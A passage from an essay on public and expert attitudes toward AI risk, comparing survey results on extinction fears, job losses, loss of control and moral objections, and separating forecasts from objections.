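| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Worry that government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 58% | 56% |

Experts were no less concerned than the public about control, which is not what we would expect if that concern came from ignorance of the technology. Their disagreement with the public over jobs looks more like the familiar one between experts and lay people, but the experts aren't necessarily right. They know more than the public about what AI can do, but not necessarily about how employers will respond. Many also earn their living from AI, which may bias them in the same direction as Slovic's industry toxicologists. The survey is also old for this field.

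The German research found a similar split. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts rated the AI developments they were asked about as more likely to happen than the public did, but also as less risky and more beneficial. So the public's greater worry didn't come from overestimating what AI would be able to do.

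Fear of extinction doesn't follow the pattern in which people who know more about AI worry less. In the late 2024 YouGov poll, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. People can overrate their own knowledge, but YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that people who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as others that some technology would end humanity (43 per cent against 41). Among the 111 specialists in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the least concerned tended to know least about the main ideas in AI safety research.

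That last result may mean that learning the arguments makes specialists more worried, or that worried specialists are more likely to learn them. Either way, it would be hard to argue that only people who don't understand AI fear extinction.

### Forecasts and objections

Some of these worries are predictions, which events could prove wrong. Others are objections that would apply even if AI worked well, and several combine the two.

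| Worry | How common it is | What kind of worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 27% of voters call it likely | Forecast |
| Job losses | 71% expect fewer jobs over 20 years | Forecast, often with a complaint about fairness |
| Misinformation and scams | Among the top three of Travis M.'s 16 worries | Forecast about how often, objection to the deceit |
| Who gains and who loses | Many expect the low-paid to lose and technology companies to gain | Forecast about incomes, objection to the unfairness |
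| Loss of human control | About 80% call preventing it a high priority | Objection for some people, forecast of a takeover for others |
| Crossing moral boundaries | 59% think AI will do so | Mainly an objection |

The public's forecast of job losses is the clearest candidate for correction, because economists can eventually count the jobs. TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI* puts the share predicting losses at 71 per cent, up from 64. Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded a steeper rise, from 56 to 70 per cent in under a year. Many people predict losses for others but not for themselves. In late 2024, 72 per cent said they were not concerned about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI.

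Kuran and Sunstein might plausibly say that people know their own workplaces but learn about everyone else's from the news. But a person can also be right that a few million jobs will go and that their own is probably safe, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, nine workers in ten would keep theirs.

Even a correct forecast would answer only part of the complaint. If economists persuaded Theusch that driverless trucks would create as many jobs as they destroyed, he would have less reason to fear unemployment in general, but he could still ask why truck drivers should lose their jobs because of a change that mostly benefits the companies replacing them.

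The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) gives the best evidence that many people object to AI without expecting it to leave them worse off. It found that 59.4 per cent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", but only 34.9 per cent agreed that it would make life worse for the average person. At least 24.5 per cent therefore agreed with the first statement but not the second. A more accurate estimate of how AI will affect living standards would not answer their objection.
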